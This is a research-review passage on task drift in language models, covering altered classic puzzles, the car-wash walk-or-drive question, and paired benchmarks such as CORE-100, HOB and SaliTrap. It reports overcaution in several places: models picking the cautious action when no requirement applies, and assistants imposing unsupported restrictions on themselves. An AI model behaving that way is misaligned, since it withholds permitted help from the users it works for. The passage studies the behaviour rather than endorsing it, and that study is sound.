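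## When a model answers the familiar version of an altered question

A famous puzzle with one detail changed is the textual equivalent of a picture of a five-legged dog. A model may solve the original puzzle instead of the altered one in the prompt, which is the simplest form of task drift.

### A Monty Hall problem in which switching loses

In the classic Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors. One door hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a door the contestant didn't pick to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car two times out of three.

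Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability*, give a version with a different prize. Two doors hide sheep and one hides a car. One sheep, the "golden sheep", belongs to a billionaire who would pay a great deal to get it back, so the contestant wants it instead of the car. The contestant can recognise the golden sheep, but the host can't tell the two sheep apart. The contestant picks a door, and the host randomly opens one of the other doors that hide a sheep, revealing the ordinary one. Should the contestant switch?

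At the start, the chosen door is equally likely to hide the golden sheep, the ordinary sheep or the car. The table shows how the host's action changes those chances.

| Behind the chosen door | Chance at the start | Chance that the host then reveals the ordinary sheep | Chance after the host reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

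If the chosen door hides the golden sheep, the host has only the ordinary one to reveal. If it hides the car, the host has two sheep to choose from and reveals the ordinary one half the time. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{golden}\mid\text{ordinary revealed}) = \frac{\frac13\cdot 1}{\frac13\cdot 1+\frac13\cdot 0+\frac13\cdot\frac12} = \frac23$$

so the contestant should stay. The other closed door hides the car with probability 2/3, just as in the classic problem, so a contestant who wanted the car should still switch. A model that answers "switch" has given the right answer to the old question. When the three researchers tested language models for *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (2026), several models gave that answer.

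### Errors that follow the frequency of text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted errors of this general kind from the training objective, which is to predict the next word from the words before it (autoregression). They expected models to do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the correct output is a likely piece of text.

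Their argument for the second prediction starts from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

When a model decodes a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the first factor on the right should determine the answer. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will treat several outputs as possible, and the prior, $P(\text{output})$, then helps decide between them. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave as if it computed these two factors separately, not that it actually does.

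They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 had to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each shift from 1 to 25. It got 82% right for a shift of 1, 76% for a shift of 3 and at least 50% for a shift of 13, but less than 3% for every other shift. Those three shifts are the most common in C4, a public collection of web text. The shift of 2 provides the clearest evidence, because GPT-4 got only 2% right even though the method is the same as for shifts of 1 and 3.

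GPT-4's accuracy doesn't perfectly match how common each shift is. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text, which isn't public, may contain a different mix of documents from C4.

To test the effect of the output, they kept the shift at 13 and varied the hidden message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences with unlikely words in scrambled order. They also changed single words in ordinary sentences. GPT-4 decoded "owl" in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" as "own". On these altered sentences, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the more likely sentence more often than the correct one. With a shift of 10, which GPT-4 had hardly learned, one of its answers was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a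 model that has learned the task less well relies more on its prior.

Training a model to reason reduces these effects but doesn't remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but it came back when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i".

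A model can be about equally accurate on the familiar and altered versions of a task but use more computation on the altered one. GPT-4 scored 76% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 3% when it used the second letters. On the same tasks, o1 scored 100% and 99.9%, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the second letters.

### Classic puzzles with new answers

A famous puzzle combines a common task with a common answer, so these results suggest that models should be especially prone to errors on altered versions. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PHANTOM RECALL* with 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants. They wrote the variants by hand, changing a constraint, a number or another detail so that the answer would be different. In one variant of the water-jug puzzle, a man must measure out four litres to escape, but one of the jugs already holds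 exactly four litres, so the correct number of pours is zero.

The table compares pairs of models from three developers. The researchers call the first model in each pair "thinking" and the second "non-thinking".

| Models | Accuracy of each on the variants | Variants that only the first solved | Variants that only the second solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4o | 59.7% and 29.5% | 48 | 3 |
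| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.4% and 48.3% | 33 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.4% and 46.3% | 37 | 25 |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe accuracy on the original puzzles only as near-perfect, so the exact drop in accuracy is unclear, but it must be around 40 percentage points even for the best model. The thinking models did better overall, although each failed some variants that the other model in its pair solved. Paired models also differ in more than their use of reasoning, and all six models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

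To find out where the reasoning went wrong, the researchers took 50 written solutions from five small open models and treated each sentence as a step with a premise and a conclusion. A step could be sound, draw a wrong conclusion from a correct premise, have both parts wrong, or reach a correct conclusion from a wrong premise by luck. Sentences that only restated something had their own category. The researchers then had GPT-4o apply the same scheme, and its labels agreed with the human ones 71% of the time. About half of the steps were sound, and between 25% and 35% ended in a wrong conclusion. The most common fault in a premise was too little evidence for the conclusion, followed by assumptions that the puzzle didn't support.

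This scheme locates errors within a solution, but none of its categories records whether the final answer matches the original puzzle's answer. It therefore can't show how many errors came from recall.

A stricter prompt recovered only part of the loss. Its instructions were to read the problem twice, solve it step by step, check the result, and avoid memorised solutions and unstated assumptions. Accuracy on the variants rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points in the five open models. InternLM improved the most, from 26.8% to 36.9%. The reported improvement for the commercial models was about 10%.

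### Probability problems in disguise

An altered puzzle keeps the famous story but changes the answer. Other puzzles are disguised, with a new story around the same mathematics, so that a model gets less help from memory. In one problem that Avena and colleagues collected, dogs enter kennels one at a time. The first dog is untrained and picks a kennel at random. Each of the others is trained to go to its own kennel, or to a random free one if its own is occupied. The last dog has a 1/2 chance of getting its own kennel, as in a well-known puzzle about airline passengers and their seats.

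Avena and colleagues tested eight models from different developers, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and asked every question four times. The models were almost always right on well-known paradoxes, except on Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. Performance fell by an average of over 20% on the disguised versions. The weakest results came from models without step-by-step reasoning.

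The drop may understate how much models rely on memory, because some of the stronger models recognised the original problem despite the new story. It may also overstate it, because a new story can make a problem harder to follow. The researchers left one problem out of the comparison because their changed version required more work than the original.

They also compared 20 counterintuitive problems with 50 standard textbook exercises. Average accuracy was 59% on the counterintuitive problems and 96% on the exercises. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 84% on the counterintuitive set. The gap between the two averages is larger, but it is weaker evidence about memory because the sets contain different problems and may differ in difficulty.

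### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Newer models do much better on simple questions, at least when they answer each one only once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in 136 families, each with a newly written question and three close variants that change names, layout or similar details. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

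The main score is stricter. Each model answered every question six times. If $c$ of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct is

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

One wrong answer lowers a question's score from 1 to 5/15, or one third. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four questions, so it estimates the chance of getting 16 out of 16 answers right. A model that gets 23 of the 24 answers in a family right has 96% accuracy but a family score of one third.

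| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all correct | Sixteen tries across a family, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fall on a few questions that it consistently gets wrong. It therefore gets 16 out of 16 much more often than the roughly 70% expected if its errors were spread randomly over all its answers. Different models also tend to fail the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant and gave 78 wrong answers to it, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined.

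Only a small part of this unreliability looks like task drift. Kelly and colleagues had a language model sort the wrong answers by cause. It classed 73% as errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects in a picture, and 8% as cases where the tested model had solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. Those cases make up less than 1% of all answers, but that figure isn't an error rate for altered puzzles, because most of the test covers other skills.

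The variants also differ from those in *PHANTOM RECALL* in that they alter new questions rather than famous ones. Models did about equally well on the new questions and their variants, as one would expect if they had memorised neither. The researchers kept only questions on which at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the scores probably understate how reliable current models are on everyday questions.

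### Telling memory from difficulty and unclear wording

A model may fail an altered puzzle because it recalled the solution to the original, because the altered version is harder, or because its wording is unclear. Each explanation requires a different control.

Recall should produce one particular wrong answer, so a good test involves predicting that answer and counting how often it appears. McCoy and colleagues did this when they predicted that GPT-4 would write "own" for "owl". In the golden-sheep problem, the predicted error is "switch", but the question offers three options, so a model guessing at random would pick "switch" a third of the time. One would therefore need to compare the model's rate of "switch" answers with its rate on an unfamiliar problem that has the same three options.

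A model's written reasoning can also suggest that it is recalling the familiar version of a question. In one variant from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of trained shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the well-known version, the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead. One model chose the lions and explained that after three days they would be dead or extremely weak. This false claim makes little sense except as a leftover from the original, so here task drift also led to a hallucination.

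Such evidence doesn't show why models answer the familiar version of a question. Song and colleagues report two proposed reasons why models tend to stick to learned patterns when the context changes. One is that next-token training rewards completing familiar patterns, and the other is that the attention mechanism spreads attention too widely in complex tasks.

Comparing tasks that are equally complex but not equally common can rule out difficulty as the cause of errors. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%. The phrase "alphabetical order" appears in web text about 150 times as often as "reverse alphabetical order". If reverse order were harder in itself, sorting numbers should show a similar gap, but GPT-4 scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order. Those two orders appear in web text about equally often.

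An even stronger control makes the altered puzzle easier than the original, so difficulty can't explain a model's error. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) does this with Fibonacci's puzzle about a breeding pair of rabbits. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model without reasoning got this right. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, read "permanently" as "temporarily", and calculated the usual growth, much as other models replaced a redefined logic gate with the standard one.

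For puzzles that have no easier version, researchers could test four versions: the classic, the altered puzzle, and a retelling of each in an unfamiliar setting. A model should fail both altered versions if difficulty is the cause, but mainly the one with the famous story if recall is the cause. *PHANTOM RECALL* compares classics with altered versions, and the probability study mostly compares classics with retellings, so neither covers all four. Human scores are a poor substitute for this test, because Kelly and colleagues found that the kinds of question that were hardest for people tended to be easiest for models (a rank correlation of −0.64).

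Unclear wording is a problem in these tests. In another variant from *PHANTOM RECALL*, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and "all the ants randomly pick the clockwise direction". The intended chance of a collision is zero, since all the ants go the same way. The commercial models answered 3/4, which is correct if each ant picks a direction at random, and one model's output included this interpretation explicitly. A careful person might also take the odd wording for a mistake, and correcting a user's mistakes is often helpful.

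Even careful authors write many flawed questions. Kelly and colleagues removed the questions that people found difficult, then dropped 115 of the remaining 251 families because of ambiguity, wrong reference answers, grading problems, or variants that changed the task. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of their more open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers, for example by offering a choice between two explanations.

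Another control is to add a sentence telling the model to take the wording literally. If the error disappears, the model may have been correcting what looked like a mistake in the question. But the added sentence is also a hint that the question contains a trick, and people's answers depend on such expectations too. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) cites research in which children aged three to seven gradually learned which questions needed an inventive answer and which a literal one. Testers should therefore add the same sentence to the unaltered puzzles and score both versions together, to check that the model hasn't started to expect tricks everywhere.

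One can also work out the answer under each plausible reading. If someone takes the golden-sheep problem to mean that the host opened one of the other doors at random and could have revealed the car, staying and switching are equally good. Switching isn't the better choice on either reading, so unclear wording about the host doesn't justify the answer "switch".

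## Overlooked requirements: the car-wash question and paired tests

Each altered puzzle included the detail that changed its answer, but everyday questions often leave out the deciding fact because people take it for granted. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an example that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

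Walking would be good advice for most other errands at that distance. The assistants answered how to travel 50 metres instead of how to get a car washed, so the error is a small case of task drift. The prompt resembles the everyday questions that Hu and colleagues built around misleading associations, but it doesn't include the requirement that determines the answer.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models through a gateway run by the company Opper. On a single try, 11 of them correctly chose "drive". When each model answered ten times, five were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 were never right. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question by choosing between two buttons, 71.5% chose "drive". The rest may have missed the requirement too, or clicked without much thought.

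### Why a correct answer is ambiguous

Perplexity's Sonar was one of the 11 models that chose "drive" on the first try. Its stated reason was that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In all ten later runs, it gave the same reason but answered "walk".

A model could also reach the right answer, "drive", through a general tendency to choose driving as the safer option in walk-or-drive questions, whether or not the errand needs a car. Changing the errand separates the two explanations. If the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, they don't need the car, and walking is the better choice. A model that took account of the requirement should now answer "walk", while a model with the cautious tendency will still answer "drive".

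This is a paired test. In the active version of a scenario, an unstated requirement applies. In the removed version, one fact is different and the requirement no longer applies. Both versions offer the same two actions: a cautious one that satisfies the requirement (driving) and one that a prominent detail suggests (walking, because the place is near). Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model picks the cautious action in the active version, and $p_R$ the probability that it picks that action in the removed version. Li and colleagues define four measures:

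- Selectivity, $S = p_A - p_R$, is 1 for a model that always switches correctly and 0 for a model that ignores the requirement.
- Over-activation, $\text{OA} = p_R$, is how often the model acts on a requirement that doesn't apply.
- Under-activation, $\text{UA} = 1 - p_A$, is how often the model misses a requirement that does apply, as in the car-wash error.
- Selective balanced accuracy, $\text{SBA} = \frac12\left(p_A + (1 - p_R)\right) = \frac{1+S}{2}$, is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions.

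An ordinary test contains only active versions, so its accuracy score is $p_A$. Subtracting the balanced score gives

$$p_A - \text{SBA} = p_A - \tfrac12\left(p_A + 1 - p_R\right) = \tfrac12\left(p_R - (1 - p_A)\right) = \tfrac12\left(\text{OA} - \text{UA}\right)$$

A model therefore scores higher on an ordinary test than on a balanced one exactly when it over-applies requirements more often than it misses them. In the extreme case, a model that always answers "drive" has an OA of 1 and a UA of 0, so it scores 100% on an ordinary test and 50% on a balanced one.

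### One hundred pairs

Whether this matters in practice depends on which error real models make more often. To find out, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, which contains 100 scenarios whose active and removed versions differ by at most a few words. One edit changes "couch" to "lamp", because a person can carry a lamp home but not a couch.

Five annotators from a trained pool of 22 judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action in each version and the edit changed which action was better. They fixed the selection rules before querying any model. Ten models then each chose between the two actions seven times per version.

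| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | $p_A$ minus balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 0.055 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 | 0.090 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 0.083 |
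| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 | 0.075 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 | 0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 0.111 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 0.099 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 | 0.03 |

GPT-5.4 missed the requirement in about 8% of active trials and acted on an absent one in 31% of removed trials. Half the difference between these error rates is about 0.11, the gap between its ordinary score of 0.92 and its balanced score of 0.81. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it chose the cautious action in 18% of removed trials, so its ordinary score is perfect and its balanced score is 0.91. The human raters were overcautious less often, and their balanced score is only about 0.03 below their ordinary score.

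All ten models over-applied requirements more often than they missed them, and the gap was statistically significant for each. Paired scoring also changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on active versions alone but fourth on pairs, while DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second. The errors were consistent rather than random. Claude usually chose the cautious action in both versions of 19 scenarios, and there was no scenario in which it usually chose the other action in both.

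Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the raters, and by less than the margin of error. The human figures are also biased upward, because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep. Balanced accuracy weights both errors equally, although one can be much more serious than the other. Driving 50 metres to a car wash to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, but walking there to wash the car makes the trip useless. The score measures whether a model's choice depends on the requirement, so a user who cares mostly about avoiding useless trips might still prefer Claude to DeepSeek R1.

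### How distance competes with the requirement

With open models, researchers can read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly instead of counting answers. Li and colleagues did this for seven models and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance $d$, they calculated the log-odds of walking:

$$s(d) = \ln\frac{p(\text{walk})}{p(\text{drive})}$$

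A positive value means the model favours walking. The comparison test used the same distances for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near.

Suppose the requirement settles the matter. The coffee-shop curve should fall as the distance grows, but the car-wash curve should be flat and below zero, because the car has to be there at any distance. Suppose instead that the requirement is only one consideration that the model adds to the others. Then the car-wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee-shop curve and sit lower by a roughly constant amount $\delta$:

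$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

| Model | Coffee shop, log-odds at 10 m | Car wash, log-odds at 10 m | Average shift | Shortest tested distance at which it favoured driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
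| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

In all seven models, the car-wash curve followed the coffee-shop curve closely (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97) and sat below it. None of the car-wash curves was flat. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B favoured walking to the coffee shop by about 4,400 to 1 and walking to the car wash by about 130 to 1. The requirement cut the odds by a factor of 33, far too little to change the answer. As with "jelly" and "honey", the evidence shifted the odds, but the prior was stronger.

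GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, so it would pass an ordinary test of whether it understands the requirement. But its curve also falls with distance, and its shift is about the same size as Qwen3.5-27B's. It gets the answer right because it hardly prefers walking even for coffee 10 metres away. On a similar question about replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away, it favoured walking in two of six phrasings. When Wunderlich used a prompt that asked for a written reason, the model answered "drive" in only one of ten runs, so its preference also depends on the format of the question.

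The comparison with a flat line is a little too strict. Distance is a second reason to drive, so a model that fully understood the requirement might still favour driving more strongly as the distance grew. Two curves that both fall from "walk" to "drive" would also be expected to correlate highly. The stronger evidence is that six of the seven car-wash curves begin well above zero. The researchers read the probabilities before the models had written any reasoning, so these figures measure the models' immediate preferences.

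Models don't always choose the unworkable option. When Li and colleagues varied how far someone would have to carry a large purchase home, four of six models favoured the workable option at every distance, even though the curves again resembled those for a purchase that was easy to carry.

### Which requirements models miss

The same researchers wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, to see how far the problem extends beyond car washes. It includes 142 active scenarios covering five types of requirement. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times in their own words, and another language model graded the answers. The table shows average accuracy on the active scenarios alongside the results for the ten models in CORE-100.

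| Type of requirement | Example | HOB accuracy | CORE-100 $p_A$ | CORE-100 $p_R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 92.3% | 20.6% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is unfit to drive | 93.3% | 99.5% | 21.5% |
| Scope | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% | 99.6% | 21.4% |
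| Procedural | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 99.7% | 28.0% |

Presence was the hardest type of requirement for 12 of the 14 models in HOB. It was also a weakness in CORE-100, where models rarely missed any requirement except presence and, less often, capability. They over-applied all five types at fairly similar rates. Models differed widely on presence scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the cautious action when it was needed, while GPT-5.4 did so in 47% of trials and Llama 4 Scout in 28%. There were only 16 such scenarios, and the fame of the car-wash question may have helped models trained after it spread.

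Models also did better when the misleading detail was weaker. Nineteen HOB scenarios came in three versions that varied the strength of this detail. In one scenario, the car wash was "literally 50 meters" from the front door, ten minutes away on foot or about two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest detail to 76.1% with the middle one and 84.3% with the weakest, consistent with the distance curves.

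HOB also has 141 rewrites that remove the requirement. Accuracy on them was lower for 11 of the 14 models, which suggests over-caution, but most of the rewrites changed more than one fact. For example, the gift-card version of the car-wash question adds a friend's birthday. The researchers checked 100 rewrites, and only 4 were close enough to the original to meet the standard they later set for CORE-100.

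Grading can distort such comparisons too. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from CORE-100 with two sets of instructions. When GPT-5.4 was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, its grades matched the recorded choice every time. When the instructions also described the requirement from the active version, it made the over-activation error that the test was meant to detect, marking 95 of 96 correct answers to removed versions as wrong.

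### Impossible requests surrounded by numbers

One of the two options in the car-wash question works, but in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied requests in which no plan can work as described. Their test, SaliTrap, has 1,145 items, each with prices, distances or times that invite calculation. In one, a user asks how many trips it takes to carry 300 kilograms of sand in a standard funnel whose outlet must stay open. In another, a student plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise an exam score released the day before yesterday. To pass, a model must point out the impossibility and decline to make the plan.

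Of the 12 models in the test, Claude Opus 4.7 did best and avoided 54.8% of the traps. GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%, eight models avoided less than 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 avoided 8.8%.

Wu and colleagues selected the items for provoking failures, so these results don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Four models took turns attempting the candidate items. An item could enter the final set if the model that tried it missed the trap and the wording was natural enough. If a model detected the trap too easily, another model rewrote the item to hide the problem better. The four models were also among the 12 in the final test, so the selection may have lowered their scores relative to the others.

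Some models noticed the problem and complied anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of all items and Kimi-K2 on 42.4%. Wu and colleagues report much higher compliance rates, 86.2% and 81.8%, for responses that showed awareness of the problem, but they left out responses in which the model noticed it and refused. With those included, both models complied in about 56% of the cases where they noticed the problem at any point.

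Compliance of this kind can be helpful. One user wants to spend amusement-park tokens at a supermarket that takes 30 yuan off a 280-yuan purchase. A helpful reply might explain that the shop won't accept tokens, then add that the bill comes to 250 yuan in ordinary money. This reply would fail under the grading rules if the calculation after the warning were long enough.

Wu and colleagues asked four models about the impossible premise by itself, using the cases in which the model had mentioned the problem but complied anyway. At least 90% of the replies were correct. They conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. This is convincing for these cases, since the models had already mentioned the problem. The result is much weaker evidence about responses that never mentioned it, where the model may have lacked the knowledge or failed to connect it to the task.

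Models also avoided traps less often in items with more numbers. This agrees with the effect of strong details in HOB, although items with many numbers may also be harder for other reasons.

SaliTrap has no matching set of feasible requests, so a model that objected to every plan could score 100%, just as a model that always recommends driving could get full marks on the active car-wash questions.

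### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

The car-wash question quickly attracted attempts to fix the error with better instructions. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with several system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. One of them required the model to set out the Situation, Task, Action and Result before it answered, a scheme called STAR that people use to prepare for job interviews. Each version had 20 trials:

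- With no system prompt, the model never said "drive".
- Telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference.
- Adding the STAR scheme to the adviser role produced 17 correct answers.
- Adding personal details to the role instead, including the fact that the car was parked in the driveway, produced 6.

Under STAR, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. Jo argues that writing down the goal helps because it puts the requirement into the text from which the model predicts its next words. That fits the results, but the evidence comes from one question and one model.

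The gain didn't carry over to a longer prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original ten-line STAR prompt, and the model answered correctly in all 100 trials of a repeat run. Jo then put STAR inside a working interview-coaching product's prompt, which had more than 60 lines. The model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

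Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may push the model to give its conclusion before it reasons. In one separate test, the reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps and ended by advising the user to drive. But in the 20 trials with the first profile, no reply mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model usually missed the requirement altogether rather than noticing it too late. The long prompt also included an instruction to play a job candidate and differed from the short one in many other ways. Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so some of its perfect score may be due to the newer model rather than STAR.

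Both studies used only the active version of the question, so a prompt that made the model always recommend driving would have looked just as successful.

Li and colleagues ran the missing comparison on CORE-100 with other prompts. They told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt gave a statistically significant improvement in selectivity, a rise of 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break down the goal. Six of the 12 estimated changes were negative.

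An ordinary test, which uses only the active versions, can miss errors that a prompt causes. On CORE-100, asking GPT-5.4 to list conditions left its accuracy on the active versions almost unchanged (up 0.004) but raised over-activation on the removed versions by 0.049. A fourth prompt, which told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable, raised DeepSeek R1's over-activation by 0.31 and barely affected its accuracy on active versions.

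In HOB, the same prompt for listing conditions raised the share of the 500 questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. Llama 4 Scout's share rose by 6.6 points, to 57.8%, but its improvement on the rewrites without a requirement hid a drop from 66.9% to 57.0% on the active scenarios. GPT-5.4 improved on both, so over-caution can't explain its gain. CORE-100 differs from HOB in wording, answer format and grading, any of which might explain why the gain disappeared there.

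These results don't refute Jo's first study, because Li and colleagues didn't try STAR or test prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their closest prompt to STAR, which breaks down the goal, made no significant difference to GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. It seemed to reduce GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity, but that effect wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Wu and colleagues report larger gains on SaliTrap. Telling the models to check first whether the tools and conditions make the task possible raised GLM-5.1's avoidance rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. But every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so the scores don't measure whether the instruction also made the models reject sound plans.

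There is stronger evidence that stating the requirement in the question helps. In CORE-100, adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on active versions by 0.16 more than adding an irrelevant clause of similar length. The difference was 0.12 for GPT-OSS-120B and at most 0.07 for the models that seldom missed requirements. However, the user must first notice the requirement, which is the part of the reasoning that the model tends to miss.

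### Whether the information is inside the model

A model that answers "walk" may have failed to infer the requirement, or may have inferred it and given it too little weight. To investigate this difference in two open models, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell active prompts from removed ones. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B on scenarios it hadn't seen in training.

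They then copied a model's activations from a prompt that stated the requirement into its run on a prompt that left it unstated. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the log-odds of the correct action by 6.4, multiplying the odds by about 600. When the requirement didn't apply, the same change moved the log-odds by only −0.84. In GPT-OSS-20B, the log-odds barely changed (−0.07) on prompts where the requirement applied.

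The Qwen result is good evidence that information about the requirement can change the decision if the model represents it strongly enough. The GPT-OSS result is harder to interpret because the model may not use that information, or may use it at a different layer or position from the one the researchers changed. A probe can also succeed by detecting differences in wording that happen to correlate with the requirement. Two models with such different results are too few to support the paper's general conclusion that models know about the requirement but fail to use that knowledge.

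None of these experiments shows that pre-training is the cause. Advice to walk short distances is probably common in ordinary text, and it would be a frequent shortcut in Hu and colleagues' key–task model. But none of the studies counted how often such advice appears in a training corpus or compared a base model with the assistant built from it. Li, Zhang and colleagues explicitly limit their claims to behaviour. Over-caution could instead come from post-training that rewards safe-sounding answers, and post-training that rewards helpfulness could explain why models carry out plans they have just called impossible.

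The CORE-100 results come from July 2026, and the newest models in SaliTrap are from that spring, so neither test covers the models released since September. Kelly and colleagues found that several of those newer models answer easy questions very reliably, but the study's question variants don't remove a requirement, so they can't show whether the models are over-cautious.

*OptionWorld* (October 2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, indirectly hints that over-caution persists in some recent systems. It classifies 1,936 failures by six assistants and attributes 18.9% of them to unsupported restrictions that the assistants imposed on themselves. For the assistant named Fable, the share was 23.4%. These are shares of failures, not error rates, and the tasks have no paired versions in which the restriction would have been justified.

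## Losing the task over a long exchange

A model can start a task correctly and stop following it later. In the earlier example, the user's fifty-word limit is still at the top of the transcript when the replies start to exceed it, but the model wrote most of the text that follows the instruction.

### How a transcript can outweigh an instruction

A chatbot predicts its next tokens from text that includes its own earlier replies. In ordinary text, earlier passages are a good guide to later ones. A formal letter stays formal, and several long paragraphs are usually followed by another. If a chatbot has been told to keep its replies under fifty words, a reply that breaks the limit is therefore evidence, for a text predictor, that the next one will break it too.

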